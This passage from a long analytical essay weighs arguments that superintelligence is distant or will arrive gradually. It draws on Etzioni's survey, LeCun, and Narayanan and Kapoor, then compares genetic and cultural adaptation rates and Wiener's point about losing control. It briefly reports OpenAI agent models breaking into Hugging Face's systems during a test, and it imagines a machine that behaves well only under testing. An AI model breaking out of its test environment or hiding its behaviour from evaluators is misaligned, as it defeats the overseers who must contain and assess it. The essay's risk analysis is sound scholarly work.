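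Bishop's own argument, which he calls Dancing with Pixies, is about consciousness. If a robot became conscious merely by passing through the right sequence of physical states, anything else that passed through an equivalent sequence would be conscious too. Bishop argues that, if we label the states in a suitable way, almost everything passes through such a sequence, even a cup of tea. He considers it absurd that all these things would be conscious, so he rejects machine consciousness.

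The last argument comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their insight cannot consist of following rules of that kind.

Only Penrose's argument is about what machines can do. The man in the Chinese Room gives the right answers, and a machine could plan a cyberattack well without understanding or feeling anything. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so Searle's argument and Dancing with Pixies could both be sound without refuting the warning. The usual reply to Penrose is that a mathematician can tell that Gödel's statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about whatever rules govern a human brain. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI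 and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Penrose could answer that they did it without insight, but that would mean a machine can write such proofs without insight.

Bishop still thought AI could threaten human existence, even without becoming more intelligent than people. As a member of a committee of experts on robot arms control, he feared that poorly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis when they met one another. His disagreement was with Hawking's reason for worrying, so it offers little reassurance about control.

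### Mars, iPods and the next few hundred years

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that overpopulation there might become a problem one day, perhaps in hundreds of years, but nobody had yet landed on Mars and he did not see how to work on the problem productively.

Ng's comparison combines two of the claims: Mars is far from overpopulated, and a planner today would not know where the colonists would live or what they would need. But overpopulation happens slowly, and a census would give the colonists decades of warning, so the comparison suits only someone who already believes that superintelligence will arrive gradually.

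Stuart Russell later proposed a different comparison, in which humanity is already working on a plan to move everyone to Mars without having considered what they will breathe there. This answers the claim that the danger is distant, since the people in his version are trying to get there sooner. It is a weaker answer to the claim that early safety work would be wasted, because researchers still disagree about which safeguards a superintelligent machine would need, while everyone knows that colonists need air.

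Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. He gave his reasons most fully in a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. One common error it describes is assuming that exponential growth will continue. The storage on a top iPod doubled about once a year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256 because customers did not need more.

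Brooks also warned against judging a machine's competence from its performance. A person who can caption a photograph "people playing frisbee in the park" almost certainly knows roughly how big a frisbee is and that it is not food, but a program that produced the same caption in 2017 had neither piece of information. He added that people would meet less capable and merely troublesome machines first and would adapt, so a superintelligence would not suddenly appear in an otherwise unchanged world.

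The warning about competence was right about the programs of 2017, but its example is out of date, because current chatbots easily answer such questions about frisbees. His point about exponential growth is still good, but it has to be applied case by case, because AI developers have not yet decided they have enough computing power. Neither point supports the estimate of "a few hundred years". If experts are bad at predicting when AI will reach some level, they can't reliably rule out that it will happen soon. The argument that superintelligence will not appear in an unchanged world is the most useful of the three, but it supports the view that superintelligence will arrive gradually, not that it is far off.

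### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle how far off superintelligence is by asking experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. The AAAI elects fellows for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question quoted Bostrom's description of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it.

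Eighty fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose never. Etzioni counted the last two groups, 92.5 per cent of the total, as placing superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He presented the result as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

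Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that the survey had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about it, had himself answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom was not an alarmist about timing either, since he thought experts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could equally well have said that 75 per cent of the experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

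Their objection defeats Etzioni's use of the survey, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000, and people would prepare very differently for the two. But they don't refute the claim that superintelligence is far off, because they deny that the experts' dates matter without showing that the dates are wrong.

Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey that Bostrom had helped to run. It included the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. That evidence is also thin, since only 29 of the 100 replied. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range predictions about technology, puts the response rate for the whole survey at 31 per cent. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the people running the survey had organised,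 and were probably more interested in superintelligence than most AI researchers. So although Etzioni asked his respected group the wrong question, the survey with the better question had a less representative sample.

The fellows were right about the first ten years, the only period that has ended so far. No machine has fit Bostrom's definition since March 2016. The 25-year boundary falls in 2041, and current forecasts include dates both before and after it.

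Dafoe and Russell cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford to argue against confident predictions that superintelligence is far off. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford described the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was an eminent expert who was badly wrong about his own field, but he is only one case, and experts have also predicted advances too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Even Szilard's idea took nine years to produce a working reactor. These examples are a reason to doubt all confident predictions about dates, including predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon.

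In his reply that November, Etzioni said all three of them wanted to judge the risk by data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said time would tell about the dates.

He had a better argument than his survey. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". A very intelligent program could answer questions without ever acting on its own. He was right in principle, and AI used only in this way would be easier to control. But developers have built agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because customers want them. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test were agents.

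### LeCun on the missing parts

Yann LeCun argues that human-level AI is far off because of how current systems work. In 2026 he still held that large language models, however big, will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text. In his view they lack a good model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan by predicting the results of their actions. By contrast, a child learns within months that an unsupported cup will fall, and a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which works on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

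This argument is more informative than a survey because anyone can check whether language models acquire the abilities LeCun says they lack. It has two limits. First, developers no longer train their models on text alone, and they add memory, tools and practice at long tasks, so a future system could overcome these weaknesses and still be called a language model. Second, LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible and is trying to build the missing parts himself, with substantial funding from investors. If he succeeds, human-level AI will be closer by his own account. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that he puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, but his confidence depends on his belief that engineers can build in safeguards as they go.

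### When to start

The four scientists who wrote for The Independent in May 2014 answered people who thought superintelligence was too far off to worry about. They imagined a more advanced alien civilisation sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades." Nobody would tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, but the scientists wrote that people were treating AI in more or less this way.

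The comparison is a good answer to anyone who accepts that superintelligence is a few decades away and concludes that there is nothing to do yet. It does not answer Bishop, who denied that any such message had come. It also overlooks that engineers will have years of experience with weaker machines before they can build a superintelligent one, whereas the aliens arrive fully formed. Ng could add that people would not know how to prepare for aliens they knew nothing about.

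Russell argues more exactly that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait until the forty-fifth year to work out how to deflect it. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) makes the same case, although its two contributors expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did and denied that AI progress is exponential in general. They wanted research to begin anyway because they thought that the research and international coordination would take several decades, as with climate change.

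A small example shows why uncertainty about the length of the work matters. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in 20, 40 or 60 years, and the work on control will take 10, 30 or 50 years, with all nine combinations equally likely. If people start now, they finish in time in six of the nine cases. If they wait 15 years, they finish in time in only three, so a wait that seems short compared with the average arrival time of 40 years halves their chance of being ready.

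The example assumes that work done in the first 15 years is useful. If researchers could learn nothing useful until they had a nearly superintelligent machine to study, starting early would achieve nothing and would take talented people away from other problems. So Russell's reply fully answers the claim about distance but only partly answers the claim about wasted work.

Safety research since 2014 has had mixed results. In 2017 safety researchers developed a way to train a system on human judgements, in which people compare pairs of its attempts and training favours the kind they prefer. Amadori and colleagues credit the technique with making conversational systems like ChatGPT possible. The work was clearly not wasted, although by making AI more useful it also helped to speed up the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which had studied the control of superintelligence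 since the early 2000s, announced in 2020 that the main research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. The successful work used existing systems, which gives some support to Ng's view, but the researchers did not wait for those systems to become dangerous.

People can make some preparations without knowing how the machine will work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think some problems can wait until a trustworthy superintelligence can help, but others will arise before then or must be settled while laws and precedents can still be changed. For example, a rule about who may own a newly valuable resource is much easier to agree on before anyone owns it. Someone who thinks it is too early for technical work could still accept that political work can usefully begin.

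### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for gradual arrival in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their argument does not require AI progress to be slow. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over a long time. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, rather than as a new species, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades.

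Their argument separates stages that people often merge. *Invention* is developing a new AI method, *innovation* is developing products that use it, and *adoption* is people deciding to use those products. The law and the organisation of work then have to adjust, a process they call *diffusion*. Narayanan gives an example from software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. The invention was the large language model, and the innovation was a code editor built around one. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the adaptation still to come might be that everyone has programs made for their own needs.

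Each stage has its own speed limit. A model can do well in laboratory tests and still make a poor product. Prospect gives the example of hospital tools for predicting sepsis, which often fail in real use. Self-driving cars have taken longer than their developers expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. Once a product works, people have to learn to use it. Organisations then have to change their procedures, which can take longest of all. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) notes that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

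The standard historical case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. As the technology publisher O'Reilly retells it, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one giant electric motor, but gained little because they kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. *AI normal technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, lists similar investments that AI will need, including redesigned business processes, retrained workers and new business models.

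Faster invention might change little, because most of the delay comes after a technology is invented. Suppose a hospital technology takes 2 years to invent, 3 to turn into a product, 5 for staff to learn, and 20 for hospitals, insurers and regulators to reorganise around, or 30 years in all. If AI makes the invention ten times faster, the total falls only to 28.2 years. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor said that neither disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025 nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's opinion of their thesis.

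### How slow is adoption?

There is good evidence that businesses have been slow to adopt AI. The Indian Express article *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reported in February 2026 that 80 per cent of firms in a large survey had seen no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38 per cent of American employees told the pollster Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same share as in the previous quarter. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the spread of AI seemed "surprisingly slow" given what was possible.

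The other side points to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a product is not the same as changing how one works. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024. They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

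That last figure partly weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI had removed the barrier for all its customers at once, without their having to learn a new skill or redesign their jobs. A software update will not remove other barriers, such as medical liability, but the example shows that a slow stage can speed up.

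*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a stronger reply of this kind. A sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that hold up its own adoption. Unlike electricity, it might plan how to rearrange a factory, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. If it made every stage of the hospital example ten times faster, the 30 years would become 3. People could still choose to go slowly, and it would still take months to see whether a treatment had worked in patients. The reply therefore does not prove that AI will spread quickly, but it does mean that we cannot conclude from the history of electricity that AI will spread slowly.

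The review adds that, judging by history, even a technology that later transforms everything would raise productivity slowly at first. The weak figures of 2025 and 2026 are therefore consistent with both views. They are evidence against predictions of an economic upheaval by now, but they provide little evidence about 2035.

### Does slow adoption keep people safe?

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", so companies, governments and users have many chances to intervene. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also think people can keep control of a system without *alignment*, which means giving it goals that match those of its makers. For example, a company can limit what a program is allowed to do and monitor what it does, whatever its goals are. In their opinion, none of this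 needs a scientific breakthrough or seems particularly hard.

Slow adoption gives much less protection here than it does in the labour market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before anyone had deployed them. Hospitals and law firms that adopt AI slowly cannot delay a risk that arises inside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had configured its isolated environment badly and that better engineering would fix the problem, which would fit their view of control. But their statement that risks arise when AI is deployed is too strong.

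*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, accepts a similar limit for deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to go through the slow process of adopting a technology. For this kind of risk, the paper relies on *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Software developers have long had automatic tools that find security flaws far faster than any person could. These tools made software safer overall because defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems.

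The same essay argues against restricting the most capable models, partly because models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind, so restrictions would gain only a few months. That may well be right, but it means that hospitals, schools and power grids have months rather than decades to strengthen their defences after a dangerous capability appears. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government has been poor at this work. The leading advocates of a slow transition therefore do not claim that there is ample time to prepare for misuse.

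Critics have objected that slow change need not be normal change. *AI is not normal technology* calls it a non sequitur to argue that AI must be continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually at first. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan seems to expect systems close to artificial general intelligence within a few decades, which could do much of what people do. If so, "normal" is an odd word for AI. The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised a milder form of this objection with Narayanan in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, saying that anything on the scale of electricity still felt fairly abnormal to him. The timetable matters more than the word, because the scientists who imagined the message from the aliens also had a few decades in mind and thought that was a reason to hurry.

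### What would prove them wrong

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor treated recursive self-improvement as a secondary question. They argued that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in the supply of data, the law and other people's cooperation, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. Narayanan (2026) gave this exception more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He said that people should take the possibility seriously but that he was not losing sleep over it. This is reasonable, but it means that the case for gradual arrival holds only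 if what Good and Bostrom predicted does not happen. Evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development therefore bears directly on how much time there is.

They also think that human limitations leave machines much room to do better than people at chess, but at few real-world tasks. They made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that human ability comes from tools and training as well as biology, so it rises as the tools improve.

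The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI increased gifts to charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that giving a few pence to charity is barely against anyone's interests, and that the canvassers worked alone and without AI tools. But the second point supports the prediction only if a person with an AI assistant persuades better than the AI alone, which the experiment did not test.

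## How fast people can adapt, by genes and by culture

Narayanan and Kapoor think human ability rises as people's tools improve, while Hawking thought slow biological evolution held people back. They disagree about premise 3, that people cannot improve at a comparable pace. Each has a point, because people change both through their genes and through what they learn from one another. Researchers have measured both kinds of change, at least roughly.

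### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a short formula to predict how fast selection will change a trait:

R = h²S

S, the *selection differential*, is the gap between the average parent and the average member of the same generation, counting each parent once for every child. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Multiplying S by h² removes the part of the parents' advantage that came from good schools or good food, since genes do not carry it.

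Suppose the average score on an intelligence test is 100, and people with higher scores have slightly more children, so that the average parent scores 101. If heritability is 0.4, the next generation's average rises by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. At 0.4 points a generation, the average would take 37.5 generations to rise by one standard deviation, or about 940 to 1,125 years if a generation lasts 25 to 30 years.

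Even extreme selection would raise IQ slowly. If only the higher-scoring half of the population had children, the average parent would score about 112 and the next generation would gain 4.8 points. If heritability were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the gain would double, but it would still take a generation.

### Selection in Iceland

Selection in modern populations is much weaker than in either example, and where geneticists have measured it for education, it has tended to favour variants associated with less schooling. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They gave each person a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of a very large number of genetic variants on years of schooling, as estimated from studies in other countries. The score accounted for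 only 3.74 per cent of the differences in schooling among Icelanders, but the sample was large enough to reveal a slow trend.

Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and those who became mothers had their first child about seven months later. The difference in family size came from early births, since it disappeared when Kong and colleagues excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger. The link between the score and family size remained when they compared women with the same amount of schooling, so time spent at college cannot be the whole explanation.

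The breeder's equation can be used to convert these figures into a rate. The score is entirely genetic, so h² is 1 and the response equals the selection differential, S. The women had 2.84 children on average, so S for mothers is −0.084/2.84, or −0.030 standard deviations. For fathers it is −0.054/2.73, or −0.020. The average is −0.025 a generation. Generations are 27.5 years for women and 30 for men, so the score falls by about 0.009 standard deviations a decade. Kong and colleagues also accounted for people with high scores having their children later, which raised the estimated decline to 0.0104.

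The researchers checked this prediction against the scores of people born in different years. People with higher scores tend to live longer, which biased the sample of the oldest volunteers, so the researchers relied on those born since 1940. In that group the average score fell by 0.012 a decade, close to the prediction. They settled on 0.010 a decade as a reasonable figure for the whole period.

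In a smaller group of Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, each standard deviation of the genetic score went with 3.8 IQ points, so the decline in the score corresponds to a loss of 0.038 points a decade. The true figure could be larger, because the score misses most of the relevant genes. If all the relevant genes together account for 30 per cent of the variation in schooling, and the missing ones behave like the measured ones, the loss would be 0.30 points a decade, but that is a large extrapolation.

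Meanwhile, average IQ rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3.0 points a decade, according to a combined analysis of earlier studies that Kong and colleagues cite. This rise, which psychologists call the Flynn effect, was far too fast to be genetic, and most explanations involve schooling, health and the habits of thought that modern life encourages. The table puts these rates on one scale, taking a generation as about 29 years.

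| Cause | Change in average score per generation (IQ points) |
| --- | --- |
| Selection on the Icelandic score | −0.1 |
| The same, extrapolated to all the relevant genes | −0.9 |
| Imaginary case in which only the top half have children | +4.8 |
| Flynn effect, at its 1932–1978 rate | +8.6 |

The Flynn effect exceeds even the imaginary case. It may overstate how much more capable people became, because practice with abstract puzzles helps more on a test than in a crisis. Scores in several rich countries have also since stopped rising or begun to fall. But the Flynn effect is a clear example of people changing much faster than their genes, and in the opposite direction.

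The direction and rate of genetic change found in Iceland need not hold elsewhere. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* reports that, among 409,629 people in Britain, several polygenic scores moved by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years. That pace is similar to Iceland's, though emigration or who volunteered could explain part of the shift. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that studies in Estonia and several Nordic countries found opposite links between education and family size for men and women.

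Over a longer period, the trend was upwards. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. Variants that today predict more schooling became more common, enough to raise the genetic score for schooling by 0.63 standard deviations in ten thousand years. The genetic score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago. If the recent Icelandic trend continued, it would undo a rise of 0.63 in roughly 630 years.

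Akbari and colleagues warn that intelligence tests did not exist in the Bronze Age, so selection must have favoured something else that these variants affected. That may have been metabolism, since many of the variants are also linked to a lower risk of diabetes. Still, they found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, which supports the correction Hawking made in his last book. But the change is slow, and nobody expects natural selection to prepare people for a technology that may arrive within decades.

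### Choosing embryos

Parents could select far more strongly than nature does, and without stopping anyone from having children. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and choose which embryo to implant. In 2014, Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman estimated how much a couple would gain on average by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. They assumed the predictions for one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing from ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

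| Number of embryos | Shulman and Bostrom's estimate (IQ points) | With the Icelandic score (IQ points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 5.7 |

Their figures were a forecast of what a very good predictor could do. One would expect a spread of 7.5 points if heritability were 0.5 and geneticists knew the effect of every relevant variant. The last column gives a rough estimate of the gain from using a real score. One standard deviation of the Icelandic score corresponds to 3.8 points, and embryos from the same couple differ only about 0.7 times as much as unrelated people. For the best of ten embryos, the estimated gain is therefore 1.54 × 0.7 × 3.8, or 4.1 points.

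That is still too high, because part of a score's apparent effect comes from the home. Parents who pass on variants linked to education may also provide books and help with homework, which their child would get whichever embryo the doctor implants. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* studied 1,095 families and found that accounting for the parents' own scores shrank the link between a child's score and achievement at 16 by 34 per cent. If the same reduction applies to IQ, the gain from ten embryos falls to 2.7 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues, who modelled the question in much more detail in 2019, reached a similar figure of about 2.5.

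Predictors have improved since then, but by how much is disputed. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the company Heliospect was telling prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. Even if that is true, only children whose parents use the service would gain. If one in twenty children born in a year gained six points, the average for all children born that year would rise by 0.3 points.

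The best argument for taking embryo selection seriously is its possible effect on the number of exceptionally intelligent people, some of whom might work on controlling AI, rather than on the average. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. That share would increase more than ninefold if a group's average rose by 11.5 points, but would less than double if the average rose by 2.7 points.

Embryo selection also involves the delay Hawking described. A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045, and might be an experienced researcher by 2055. Shulman and Bostrom discussed a way to shorten the delay. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, make new embryos from them and select again, without anyone being born in between. They estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 IQ points. Researchers have bred mice from such eggs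 and sperm, but no human children. Even if the method worked in humans, it would remove only the wait between rounds, because the child from the last embryo would still have to grow up.

So Hawking's premise holds for biology, even when people deliberately improve it. Embryo selection is too slow to help people keep up if superintelligence arrives before about 2050, but it could matter if superintelligence arrives in 2150, because four or five generations of selection with good predictors could make a substantial difference. Links between brains and computers would avoid the wait for new generations, but the human brain would still limit the speed of the combined system.

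### Franklin, Amundsen and the kayak keel

However, people rarely adapt to a new danger by evolving. In 1845 the British explorer Sir John Franklin took two ships into the Arctic with a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped them off King William Island, and every man eventually died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) points out that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had about two years to work out how to live there. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. He and his crew survived.

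This is cultural adaptation, and Boyd and colleagues explain why it takes more than copying. If people only copied one another, they would avoid the effort of learning, but nobody would notice when the world changed, and their habits would go out of date. Copying helps a population when people use it selectively. They can learn for themselves where that is easy and copy where it is hard. They can improve slightly on a design that already works, and their children can then start from the improved version. They can also copy whoever is most successful, without knowing why that person succeeds.

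The keel of the Greenland kayak developed in this way. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters found that a kayak swung off course before they could aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not work, and then fixed a half-sunk board to the stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder. The board was noisy and tended to break. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but were so embarrassed by their crude boards that they hid them under the water. The hidden boards turned out to keep the kayak straight. Over the next fifty years, hunters improved these boards into the modern keel, which nobody had set out to design.

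Fifty years is less than two generations, far too short for natural selection to have produced a comparable change. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how many people of modest intelligence can together produce things no single genius could invent. This is the best reason to reject Hawking's description of people as limited by their genes, which would have been wrong for the Inuit when guns arrived.

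But the kayak also shows what cultural adaptation needs. The problem stayed the same for fifty years, so an improvement made in 1830 was still useful in 1870. Boyd and colleagues' model depends on this, since people do well to follow custom only if their surroundings are not too variable. The hunters could also survive their mistakes, because a bad rudder might lose them a seal but would not destroy the community. They could easily tell a good rudder from a bad one. It is harder for people who eat bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, to tell whether their food is safe, because small amounts of the poison have no taste but do serious damage over years. They rely on long soaking and roasting that an intelligent newcomer might well skip.

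A superintelligence might meet none of these conditions. It might change within months, a single mistake might be final, and a machine that behaved well only during tests would be like the manioc. Amundsen also had neighbours who already knew how to live on King William Island, but nobody has lived with a superintelligence. People can practise on weaker AI systems, which helps if those systems are similar enough to later ones.

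Copying successful people spreads their mistakes along with their skills, and Boyd and colleagues argue that this drawback is unavoidable. If the most admired AI companies all skip a precaution, newer companies may conclude that it is unnecessary.

### How much faster is culture?

Most writers assume that culture changes faster than biology. Perreault (2012) tested this assumption in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* by comparing 573 measurements of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses with 503 measurements of change in the bodies of animals. Both kinds of change look faster over short periods, because ups and downs partly cancel out over long ones, so he had to correct for the length of the period to compare them fairly.

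| Period | Typical change in technologies | Typical change in animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About one month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Culture changes faster than genes, but by much less than Hawking's comparison of books with one bit a year of DNA would suggest. Hawking compared amounts of information, while Perreault measured how much longer or thicker objects became, so a phone the same size as last year's would count as unchanged, however much better it was. Many of the animals he studied also had short lives, which let them evolve quickly. When he measured change per generation, culture changed faster over every period, including periods shorter than a human generation.

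The biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues got a more surprising result in 2020. Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) reports that they found American pop songs, nineteenth-century novels, articles in a medical journal and cars changed at about the same speed as a dozen animal populations. The animals were an unusually fast group because, according to Scientific American, biologists had chosen to study them in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades. Perreault objected that most of them breed about once a year, and that the right comparison is with a species that lives as long as people do. Leroi agreed that even his slowest cultural objects change faster than human biology. He had no data on computers, which he expected to change much faster.

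Both studies measured objects. Perreault says he does not know whether his result extends to social norms, institutions or political structures, which are mostly what people would use to control AI. Parliaments learn more slowly than car designers. The studies refute the claim that people change only as fast as their genes, but they leave open whether the parts of human culture needed to control AI change fast enough.

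### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener had already made a version of the speed argument, without mentioning evolution, in his 1960 essay. He discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, sooner or later, but he worried that they might not understand it until after it had finished its task. They could still criticise what it did, but too late to matter, and in this way "our effective control of our machines may be nullified".

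The argument compares how long a machine takes to do something irreversible with how long people take to notice, understand what is happening, decide and act. If the machine takes less time, people have lost control, even if the machine is stupid, never improves and has no wish to resist them.

Ordinary trading software has already caused harm faster than people could work out how to stop it. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software, which sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, its staff made things worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

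The standard reply is that people can build safeguards that act as fast as the machine. American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 per cent, which gives people time to think. A rule that lets operators switch a machine off before investigating a fault can also help. Suppose a fault becomes irreversible after 30 minutes, and an operator needs 5 minutes to notice it, 60 to understand it and 1 to switch the machine off. She would be 36 minutes too late if she had to understand the fault first, but would have 24 minutes to spare if she could switch the machine off as soon as she noticed it.

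This reply works for dangers that somebody has foreseen. The people who run an exchange know to watch prices, and they can safely close it for a quarter of an hour. Such a rule is harder to write for a system that does thousands of different jobs, where nobody knows which number would reveal the trouble, or for one that runs a hospital and cannot safely stop. Wiener himself advised that people's understanding of their machines should grow in step with what the machines can do. He added that if people could not interfere once a machine had started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

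The same argument applies over months as well as minutes. If independent testers need a year to understand an AI model and its developer releases a better one every four months, three newer models will be out by the time they finish. Their findings may still be useful, as the kayak hunters' were, but only if the new models share the old one's faults. Together, Wiener's argument and Boyd and colleagues' condition about variable surroundings imply that culture lets people keep up as long as its lessons stay true for longer than they take to learn.

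Hawking was right that machines can change faster than human genes, but people have never relied on their genes to control a technology. The more serious question is whether human judgement and institutions can keep up with machines, and the answer is not fixed in advance. People can respond faster or make the machine wait. Biology still matters in a smaller way, since it limits how fast one person can read and think. At 240 words a minute, a 150,000-word record of what an AI system did takes over ten hours to read, and ten people who divide it between them may miss a pattern that runs through the whole record.

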